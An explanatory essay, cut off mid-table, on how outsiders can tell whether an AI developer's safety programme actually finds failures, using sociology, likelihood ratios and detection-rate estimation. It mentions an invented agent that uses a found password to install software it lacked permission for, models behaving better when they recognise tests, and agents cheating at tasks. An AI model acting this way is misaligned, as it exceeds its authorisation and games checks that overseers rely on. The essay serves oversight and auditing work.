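# How to Tell Whether an AI Safety Programme Works or Is Only for Show

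## What a working safety programme does and why outsiders cannot easily see it

A safety programme consists of the people, rules, tests and monitoring an organisation uses to try to find and correct dangerous failures. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical companies and hospitals have run such programmes for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have built theirs within the last few years. They publish policies, test results, risk reports and sometimes accounts of things that went wrong. Regulators and customers have to judge whether a programme works mainly from this material, but an organisation can produce all of it whether or not its programme finds any dangerous failures.

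### From noticing a failure to checking the correction

A working programme repeats five steps. A person or an automatic monitor notices a failure. Someone reports it to the people who can act on it. They investigate until they know why it happened. They then take corrective action, changing something so that the failure does not recur. Finally, someone checks the change, and the correction counts as complete only once the check shows that it works.

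An incident is an event in which a safeguard fails and harm or unauthorised action follows. A near miss could have become an incident but did not, and a good programme treats both in the same way. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief written after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken into outside companies' systems, recommends a similar process. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents and preserve the relevant data. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases, and someone would check that the developer had made the changes it planned.

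If each of the five steps in the cycle succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 33% of failures (0.8^5) end in a correction that someone has checked. Real steps are not independent (a company short of investigators is probably also short of people to check repairs), so this figure is only an illustration. Failures that nobody notices at the first step, unlike those dropped later, leave no trace in the later records. A company that notices only one failure in ten but corrects all of those will have a list of corrective actions with none outstanding.

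An invented example shows how a programme can have every document and still fail at each step. A company uses its own AI agent to write software. It has a monitoring policy, an incident form, a template for investigations, a tracker for corrective actions and an annual review. One night the agent, which does not have permission to install a program, finds an engineer's password in a file and uses it to install the program anyway. The monitor flags the event along with 400 others that week, and the person on duty has time to read only 50 of them.

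If she happens to read this alert, she may still close it, because the incident form has a box for the harm caused and there was none. If she files the form instead, the investigator has two days and writes "password left in file" as the root cause, without asking why the agent used a password that was not its own. The corrective action is an email reminding staff not to leave passwords in files, and it is marked closed when the email goes out. At the end of the year the reviewers report that the company has closed 100% of its corrective actions, although nobody has given the agent the same task again to see what it does.

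### Effective and presentational programmes

An effective programme finds a large share of its failures and corrects them in time. A presentational programme mainly affects how the organisation looks, whatever its staff intend. Most programmes lie somewhere between the two, and a company's programme may be more effective for some dangers than for others. For example, the company might test thoroughly whether its models help people build biological weapons but hardly monitor what its own AI agents do on its network.

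Both definitions depend on a programme's effects, not on anyone's motives. Nobody in the invented company lied, and each person did roughly what the procedure required. A programme can be presentational even when its staff are sincere and hard-working, so calling it presentational is not an accusation of fraud.

Sociologists have studied this gap between form and substance for half a century. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. A firm with the right departments and policies gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work. But general rules fit particular work badly, and a firm that closely compared its work with its rules would mostly document its own inconsistencies. So the organisation lets its work diverge from its formal structure, which Meyer and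 Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave the details to professionals, keep the goals vague, and continue inspections as a ceremony. Information about results tends to disappear. Meyer and Rowan gave the examples of hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

Meyer and Rowan did not think this dishonest. They wrote that the confidence people inside such an organisation show one another is "in no way fraudulent" and may be the most sensible way of getting good work out of people whose official rules do not fit the job. They expected more decoupling where outsiders cannot easily inspect the output. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a car maker has to keep its structure fairly close to its output, but they can't inspect a school leaver's education in the same way. The safety of an AI model is much more like the education, which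 is a reason to expect decoupling in AI safety programmes, though not evidence of it in any particular one. The 1977 paper offers propositions and illustrations rather than measurements.

Westphal and Zajac (2001) later followed large American corporations over six years. Investors at the time wanted signs that boards had their managers under control, and one accepted sign was a programme to buy back the company's own shares. Some corporations that announced these programmes bought the shares, while others left the programmes largely symbolic. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate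 and sometimes emerged without anyone intending it.

The decoupling described so far is between policy and practice, where people do not follow the rules. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the research and argued that a second kind, between means and ends, had become more common and more consequential. In this kind, the organisation does what its policy requires, but what it does has little connection with the goal. They expected this to make internal structures ever more complicated, keep reform from ever finishing, and divert resources from the organisation's main purpose.

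An AI company would have the second kind if its policy required a set of tests before each release and staff ran every test on every model, but the results did not predict how the model behaves once people use it. This could happen, for example, if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. An auditor who checked only whether staff had run the tests would find nothing wrong.

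Fixing one kind of decoupling, in which people don't follow the rules, can worsen the other, in which following the rules doesn't achieve their purpose. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, made this argument about voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for timber or fish. He called a field opaque when observers have trouble seeing what people do, what causes what, and what the results are. Cheating is easy in such a field, so those who write the standards turn to concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives. These rules secure compliance, but they suit complicated and varied situations badly and leave people little room to use judgement. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the studies he cites on whether such standards help the environment had mixed results. Some found a clear benefit, some a modest one, and some no benefit or even harm. Still,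 AI development fits his description of an opaque field fairly well. A regulator who prescribes one fixed set of tests may get developers to run them faithfully without making AI much safer.

Outsiders can send in an independent auditor to check an organisation's claims and practices against a standard. But in *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that people had come to expect more of audits than audits can deliver. Political demands for accountability had spread auditing from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Organisations reshape their work so that an auditor can check it, the auditor examines the internal controls more than the work itself, and the public is reassured because an audit took place. Power's subtitle calls such audits "rituals of verification". He describes a way audits can fail, which doesn't show that they all do. In the invented company,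 an auditor could have avoided this ritual and learned something by giving the agent its task again instead of counting closed actions.

### What a frontier developer's programme contains

The public part of the programme usually starts with a safety policy, which most companies call a frontier safety framework or something similar. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them that year. A framework typically names the dangerous abilities the company will look for and sets thresholds at which certain safeguards must be in place. If the company cannot put them in place, it should pause. A good framework also makes clear who makes these decisions and who checks them.

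Most frameworks are much looser than that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. For important steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its word. The scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that.

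The frameworks have begun to gain legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

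The second part is testing before release. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, check whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. They also look for misalignment, where the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The frameworks focus on dangers that companies have already named, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown ones, which is a weakness in the first step of the cycle.

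The third part, monitoring of internal use, gets less public attention. A developer's own staff often work with a new model before any customer does, and they may give it access to the company's code and computers. Anthropic says it reviews a model before deploying it internally, then uses automated monitors to check records of what the model did. It also describes measures meant to block harmful actions as they happen, such as sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and the review of proposed code changes. The evaluation organisation METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

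Risk reports, which are a recent form, combine the other parts into an argument that the remaining danger is acceptable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own policy. They concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. By August 2026, its risk report had grown to 186 pages.

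### Why so little of this is visible from outside

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of what a monitor misses would help people evade it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential, and conclude that publication alone cannot give outsiders well-founded trust. Assessors who are given access usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish.

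METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report were done on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with AI that speeds up AI research, the company also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the text, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers with only the public version can't fully retrace that judgement.

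Safety work would be technically difficult for outsiders to judge even if companies published far more. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether its result holds in other conditions. Readers also usually cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Answering these questions takes specialists with access to the model and the people who tested it.

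The worst outcomes are also rare, so a clean record over a few years is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one company has a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, yet it has a 95% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.5% for the second. The ratio of two such probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is the usual measure of how well evidence distinguishes between two possibilities. Older industries improved their safety partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues observe that some of the harms people fear from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave nobody the chance to learn that way.

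Commercial pressure affects what companies do as well as what they show. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development costs so much that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy. These arguments about incentives give outsiders reason to ask for evidence, but they don't establish that a particular company has cut corners.

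Other dangerous industries have dealt with similar obstacles through visibility mechanisms, which let others see what a programme finds and does. Under incident reporting, a company tells an authority or its peers about its failures and sometimes its near misses. In an independent audit, an outside examiner reviews the company's claims and practices. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within the company, with access close to an employee's. In an inspection, an authority can enter the company, demand evidence and impose consequences. Protected channels let employees pass on what they know when the official route has failed.

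## Deciding which published evidence can tell the two apart

Audits and inspections require the company's consent or legal authority, so most people who judge a safety programme start with what the company has published. For each item, they can ask how likely a company with an effective programme would be to publish it, and how likely a company whose programme is only for show would be. If the two answers are nearly the same, the item can't help them tell which kind of programme the company has, however long and detailed it is.

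### Working out what a piece of evidence is worth

Dividing the probability for an effective programme by the probability for a presentational one gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves a reader's opinion where it was. A higher ratio favours the view that the programme is effective, and a lower one counts against it. To use the ratio, the reader puts her opinion in the form of odds and multiplies:

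odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a regulator thinks a company's safety programme is equally likely to be effective or only for show. She then learns that the company has published a safety policy. If 95% of companies with effective programmes publish one, and 90% of companies with programmes that are only for show do too, the odds that the programme is effective rise from 1 to 1 to about 1.06 to 1, or from a probability of 50% to about 51%.

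Suppose instead she learns that the company has disclosed a serious failure it found itself. If 60% of companies with effective programmes would do this and only 10% of the others would, the ratio is 6 and her belief that the programme works rises to about 86%. All these percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the regulator learns | Probability if effective | Probability if presentational | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
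|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a safety policy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| It publishes no safety policy | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| It discloses a serious failure it found itself | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.00 | 86% |
| It discloses no such failure | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 31% |

When nearly every company has a policy, having one is weak evidence that the programme works, but lacking one is a fairly bad sign. The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting opinion. Someone who gave the programme only a 20% chance of working would raise that to 21% after reading the policy and to 60% after the disclosure.

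Readers can easily go wrong when they add up many weak pieces of evidence. Ten documents with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would together raise a 50% belief that the programme works to about 63%, but only if they were independent. Usually the same few people write them for the same audience, and a company that publishes one tends to publish the rest, so ten documents may be worth hardly more than one. It also helps to assess the evidence separately for each danger.

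### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained why some signals separate good from bad. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see her education. In Spence's example, each worker in one group produces output worth 1, and each worker in the other produces 2. An amount y of education costs a less productive worker y but a more productive worker only y/2, perhaps because more productive workers find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least an amount y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

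The less productive workers will not get the education if y* is above 1, because it would cost them more than the extra pay of 1. The more productive workers will get it if y* is below 2, because it costs them only y*/2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education in this model teaches nobody anything useful. The separation depends on the difference in cost, so an employer cannot tell the groups apart by a signal that costs both the same, however expensive it is.

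Any company can write a safety policy with a few weeks of staff time. Disclosing a serious failure brings any company some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but it is harder for a company whose programme is only for show. That company must first find a serious failure, which its programme is bad at doing, and then answer questions about how it found the failure, what else it looked for and how it knows the repair works. A company with an effective programme will already have most of those answers.

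US environmental law offers some evidence that disclosure works as a signal. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that reported their own violations and promised to keep policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had already begun to shift enforcement away from these facilities, and the results suggested that they were right to.

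But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies disclosed under the same policy with those the agency found itself, and the disclosed ones were mostly minor, such as missing reports and poor record-keeping. If regulators and journalists start rewarding candour, a company could fake the signal this way, by confessing to something old, harmless and already repaired. It could also disclose a failure that was about to leak anyway, or bury a serious one deep in a long document published on a busy news day.

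Suppose that companies with presentational programmes learn these tricks and the share of them that disclose something apparently serious rises from 10% to 40%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 1.5, and the regulator's belief rises only to 60%. So she should consider what the company gave up by disclosing the failure. The disclosure is stronger evidence if the company could have kept the failure secret, gives enough detail for others to check, and has to withdraw an earlier claim. A report that state law requires is still useful, but it is weaker evidence of the company's willingness to come forward.

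### Low injury rates at BP Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, many of them in temporary office trailers nearby, and injured about 180.

BP had measured safety at its American refineries mainly by personal injury rates, which had been improving. After the explosion, a panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker examined all five refineries. In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007), the panel found that BP had mistaken these rates for a sign that its process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the tanks and pipes, was acceptable.

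Most refinery injuries come from ordinary events such as falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. Handrails, gloves and driving rules prevent many of them but do nothing about a corroded pipe or a broken level gauge. A refinery can therefore have a low injury rate while its equipment decays, and a low rate is almost as likely at a dangerous refinery as at a safe one.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, counted eight earlier serious incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. An outsider would have learned far more by asking how often flammable material escaped than by asking how often people got hurt. Investigators studied this refinery because it exploded, so the case can't show how often low injury rates are misleading, but the mechanism would work the same way elsewhere.

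An AI developer could make a similar mistake by citing a falling rate of offensive answers or customer complaints. These are worth reducing, but the filters and training that reduce them may have no effect on whether an agent uses a password without permission.

### Joining a safety scheme

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded at the end of the 1980s with Responsible Care, a scheme whose members promised to follow codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. In its early years no outside body certified that members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those who broke them.

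In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether membership made a difference. They used the government's inventory of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and industry. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

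They found no sign that the scheme had sped up its members' improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more than others in their industries were also more likely to join, so anyone who took membership as a sign of a cleaner firm would have been wrong on average. This pattern makes sense if the firms with the worst reputations had the most to gain from a respectable label.

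*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants of non-members, which fits King and Lenox's earlier finding. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that the scheme cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%. Firms may have put more effort into preventing accidents because an accident can destroy a plant and harm the whole industry's reputation, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. That explanation is a guess, but the two results are a good reason not to treat a scheme as simply real or fake.

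In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when organisations keep such promises. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had formally committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the facilities had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were much less likely to follow through.

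A safety framework is therefore stronger evidence if a regulator regularly checks whether developers follow theirs, and if the company has kept earlier promises after they became inconvenient. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. The facilities they studied faced long-standing legal limits and experienced inspectors. AI developers have had few of either, so their voluntary commitments may well be weaker evidence than those in the study.

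### Clean records and the rule of three

Companies often report that a safeguard passed every test. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gave doctors a way to interpret results like this. Under the rule of three, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

The rule gives the highest failure rate at which a clean record would not be surprising. If a safeguard fails at rate p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5%, the usual cut-off for surprise, gives a p of very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials the limit is 1%, since a safeguard that fails one time in a hundred would still get through all 300 without a failure about 5% of the time.

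A failure rate of 1% is far too high for a model that handles millions of conversations. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and even that rate would mean 1,000 failures in 100 million conversations.

The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent, they resemble real use and someone would notice a failure. AI tests can violate all three conditions. Three hundred questions reworded from ten originals are closer to ten trials than to 300. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does with customers. If the checker notices only one failure in ten, 300 trials with no failure noticed are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 10%.

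A company with no reported incidents may have had none, or it may have missed them or not disclosed them. Before giving the company any credit for this, an outsider needs to know how many chances there were for something to go wrong and what share of failures the company would have noticed.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Safety frameworks are now so common among leading developers that having one is weak evidence that a developer's safety programme works. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements that the published policies share, including a timetable for tests, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. A company that wanted only to look responsible could copy all nine. Better evidence would be a numerical threshold that outsiders could see the company cross, or a named official with the power to stop a release.

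A company's promise to pause development would be strong evidence that it takes safety seriously if the company could not easily take the promise back. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make the pledge depend on what competitors do. That may be reasonable, since a pause by one company could hand the lead to a less careful one. Still, readers who counted the original pledges as strong evidence have to revise their opinion.

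A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model, describing how staff tested it and what they found. Most leading developers publish them, so here too the contents matter more than the existence of the document. Either kind of programme could produce a card with only good results. A bad result is more informative, especially if the company gives the number of trials and the exact conditions and explains what it changed before release. The overall verdict of a risk report does little to distinguish the two kinds, because few companies would publish a report concluding that their own product was too dangerous. The verdict is more informative when the company revises it for the worse.

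### Ratings of AI companies

Several organisations turn this material into scores. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026. Seven outside experts assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, decided how much weight to give each, and awarded letter grades, which the institute averaged. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

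Much of the Future of Life Institute's index rests on documents. Its evidence consisted of public material up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Of its 37 indicators, ten concern information sharing and eight concern safety frameworks and governance. The index also includes some results of tests on the models themselves. Across the areas graded, all three leading companies did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping much more capable AI under control. A company can therefore raise its overall grade by publishing more, even if nothing else changes.

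Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between the frameworks companies had published and what the companies did. The next edition, in 2026, calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the index's scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

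The newest ratings from SaferAI, a French nonprofit, are the framework scores by Stelling and colleagues, which cover how a company says it will identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the whole process. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said of an earlier round in 2025 that Google had scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few firm commitments. That makes sense for a rating of commitments, but such a rating doesn't show whether the research finds dangerous failures. Both organisations put Anthropic first, but they read many of the same documents, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

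Companies have replied to these ratings, though mostly in general terms. When both organisations published scores in July 2025, Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* that its safety work went well beyond what they had captured (*AI firms "unprepared" for dangers of building human-level systems*, 2025). After the institute's December index, xAI answered Reuters with what looked like an automatic message, "Legacy media lies" (*AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards*, 2025). Google DeepMind may well be right, and Campos's remark partly supports its claim. But a company whose programme is only for show could give the same reply, so the reply has a likelihood ratio of about 1 until Google DeepMind lets someone check its unpublished work.

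Another kind of rating tests how models behave. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in safety between models working as autonomous agents, with open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) doing worst overall. One of Gray Swan's measures is how often an agent cheats at its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

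Those last two models come from the same company, with one safety framework and one grade in the institute's index, yet one cheated about eight times as often as the other. A rating of the company's documents could not have shown this difference. However, a developer can train its next model to do well in a behavioural test's published scenarios without improving it elsewhere. Behavioural tests also measure the safety programme only indirectly. A well-behaved model is some evidence that its developer finds and corrects failures, but it does not show how the developer would handle a failure that the test left out.

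### Anthropic's contractor gap

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an unusually clear case of a company publishing evidence against itself. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers, automatic filters that block a conversation if it could help someone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models, until April 2026.

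About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admits that the screening at many vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models for weaknesses.

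The cause was a label meant for internal traffic, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. The raw transcripts survived, but none of this traffic was reviewed at the time, so the absence of alarms across 133 million exchanges was no evidence of safety. Once Anthropic knew about the gap, it had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the people on these platforms had written during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the safeguards. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, although that depends on how many dangerous conversations the model would miss.

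Anthropic also changed its February 2026 rating of the risk that its models would help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In August it decided that the rating should have been low, not very low. The cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The company's separate rating for misalignment also went from very low to low, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models.

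The disclosure is strong evidence that Anthropic reports failures honestly. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the gap, since even the company could find the affected traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts, and publishing it brought headlines like the one on Constantin's article. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi criticises many of the company's arguments but comes away with a moderately better opinion of it because it revealed so much that it did not have to. The disclosure may have hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt some competitors, though, because Anthropic has built much of its reputation on being open about safety.

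The same disclosure is poor evidence that the programme finds its failures in time. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic published its February verdict while the filters were still off. The Future of Life Institute ranked the company first in December 2025, during the gap, and again in July 2026, before the public knew of it. If the regulator in the earlier example gives the disclosure a ratio of 6, she might give the eleven months a ratio of 0.5 because she thinks an effective programme is half as likely as a presentational one to miss something so large for so long. Multiplied together, the ratios give 3, which would take her from 50% to 75%, instead of the 86% she would reach by counting only the disclosure.

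She would also have to allow for how Anthropic presented the news. It appeared in the fourth section of a very long document, and most reporters led with the misalignment rating instead. Anthropic also chose which failures to describe. thezvi's favourable opinion depends on the published failures being a large share of those of similar size, and he would think worse of the company if it was holding back many others. The outside review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered only the misalignment section, so it could not settle whether Anthropic was doing so. Anthropic's own main worry about the gap was that there might be others like it, and an outsider cannot estimate from the report how many there are.

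## Measuring how many failures the programme finds

A company's detection rate is the share of all its failures that it notices. The company can't calculate this rate from a list of the failures it has found, because it also needs to know how many it has missed. Forty failures in a year's records might be nearly all the failures that occurred, or only 1% of them. A company whose programme is mainly for show has little reason to find out which, since the answer could be embarrassing and customers rarely ask.

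People in other fields have estimated how many failures a search missed by planting failures, comparing two independent searches and rereading old records. The arithmetic is simple, and a regulator can ask for the results without knowing how an AI model works.

### Planting failures on purpose

A seeded failure is one that someone plants to see whether the programme catches it. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a company notices its AI agents using passwords without permission. With the help of one or two senior managers, she slips 20 realistic records of such events into the ordinary traffic over several months. The people who handle alerts know she may do this, but not when.

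She decides beforehand what counts as a catch. An automatic flag that nobody reads should not count, so she might require someone to open the alert and file an incident report within two days. If the staff catch 17 of the 20, the estimated detection rate is 85%.

Twenty is a small sample, so she should also report the 95% interval, which runs from about 62% to 97%. A programme with a true catch rate of 62% would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 17 or more, and one with a true rate of 97% would have about the same chance of catching 17 or fewer. The company therefore can't rule out that it misses more than a third of these failures. If the auditor planted 200 and the staff caught 170, the estimate would still be 85%, but the interval would narrow to about 79% to 90%.

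The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real failures there were. If the staff found 34 real failures of the same kind during those months, and those were 85% of the total, there were about 40 and the staff missed about six. The mathematician Harlan Mills proposed this calculation for software in the early 1970s, using bugs planted in a program.

The interval accounts only for luck. A bigger danger is that the seeds are easier to catch than real failures. People tend to plant failures they can easily imagine, which are often the ones the monitor's designers imagined too. Suppose 15 of the 20 seeds were crude and five were subtle, and the staff caught all the crude ones but only two of the subtle ones. The total is still 17 out of 20, or 85%, but if four out of five real failures are subtle, the programme catches only about 52% of all real failures (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40%).

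The auditor can reduce this problem by basing her seeds on real incidents, including those at other companies, and by having people outside the monitoring team write the seeds. She should also report the result for each type of failure separately.

Planting too many seeds can also give misleading results. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to checking luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If an auditor plants all her seeds in one week, the staff may be unusually alert and find a larger share of failures than they normally would.

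A seeded test can reveal a problem that an organisation's usual published figures don't show, as happened at American airports. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers, announced that it had found 2,212 guns in carry-on bags in 2014. That count doesn't show how many guns its screeners missed. In June 2015, ABC News reported that covert testers working for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent department, had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners had detected about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%.

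The full results were classified, so the public figure comes from a leak. The inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that his testers were auditors with no special training and that they had tested eight airports, with consistent results. He had designed the tests to cover the whole checkpoint, including the machines, procedures and people. Testing the whole checkpoint matters because one component can work well while the system fails. In one of the tests ABC described, an alarm went off correctly, but the screener who patted the tester down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

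A detection rate applies only to the kind of failure that someone tested. Screeners found 4% of the items that testers hid, but that figure can't be applied to all the guns in carry-on bags. Many of those belong to people who forgot they had packed them, and these are probably easier to find than something a tester has hidden. AI companies should name the kind of failure when they report a detection rate, for example "85% of unauthorised password use by coding agents".

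AI developers have few established detection rates to rely on. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), many techniques for monitoring AI are new and researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work. A developer that wants to know its detection rate therefore has to measure it on its own systems.

### Comparing two independent searches

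Seeds only test for failures that someone thought to plant. An auditor can use real failures instead if two groups search the same records separately. Suppose the company finds 40 failures, outsiders who have not seen the company's list find 30, and 12 failures appear on both lists.

The company had found 12 of the outsiders' 30 failures, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the failures in the records, the company also found about 40% of the total. Its own 40 failures are then 40% of about 100:

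total failures ≈ company's finds × outsiders' finds ÷ finds in common = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the two groups found 58 different failures (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain that neither has found. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of the next catch is marked.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives about 97 failures, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129. The company's detection rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 62%. This range is still useful to a regulator who had assumed the rate was 90%.

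The estimates depend heavily on how the two groups decide whether they have found the same failure. If they match their lists loosely and count 15 failures in common, the estimated total falls to 80 and the company's detection rate rises to 50%. If they are strict and count only eight, the total rises to 150 and the rate falls to 27%. They should agree on a matching rule before either group sees the other's list.

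The estimate is too kind to the company when both groups miss the same subtle cases. Suppose the records contain 100 obvious failures and 100 subtle ones, and neither group can find any of the subtle ones:

| Type of failure | Number that exist | Company finds | Outsiders find | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
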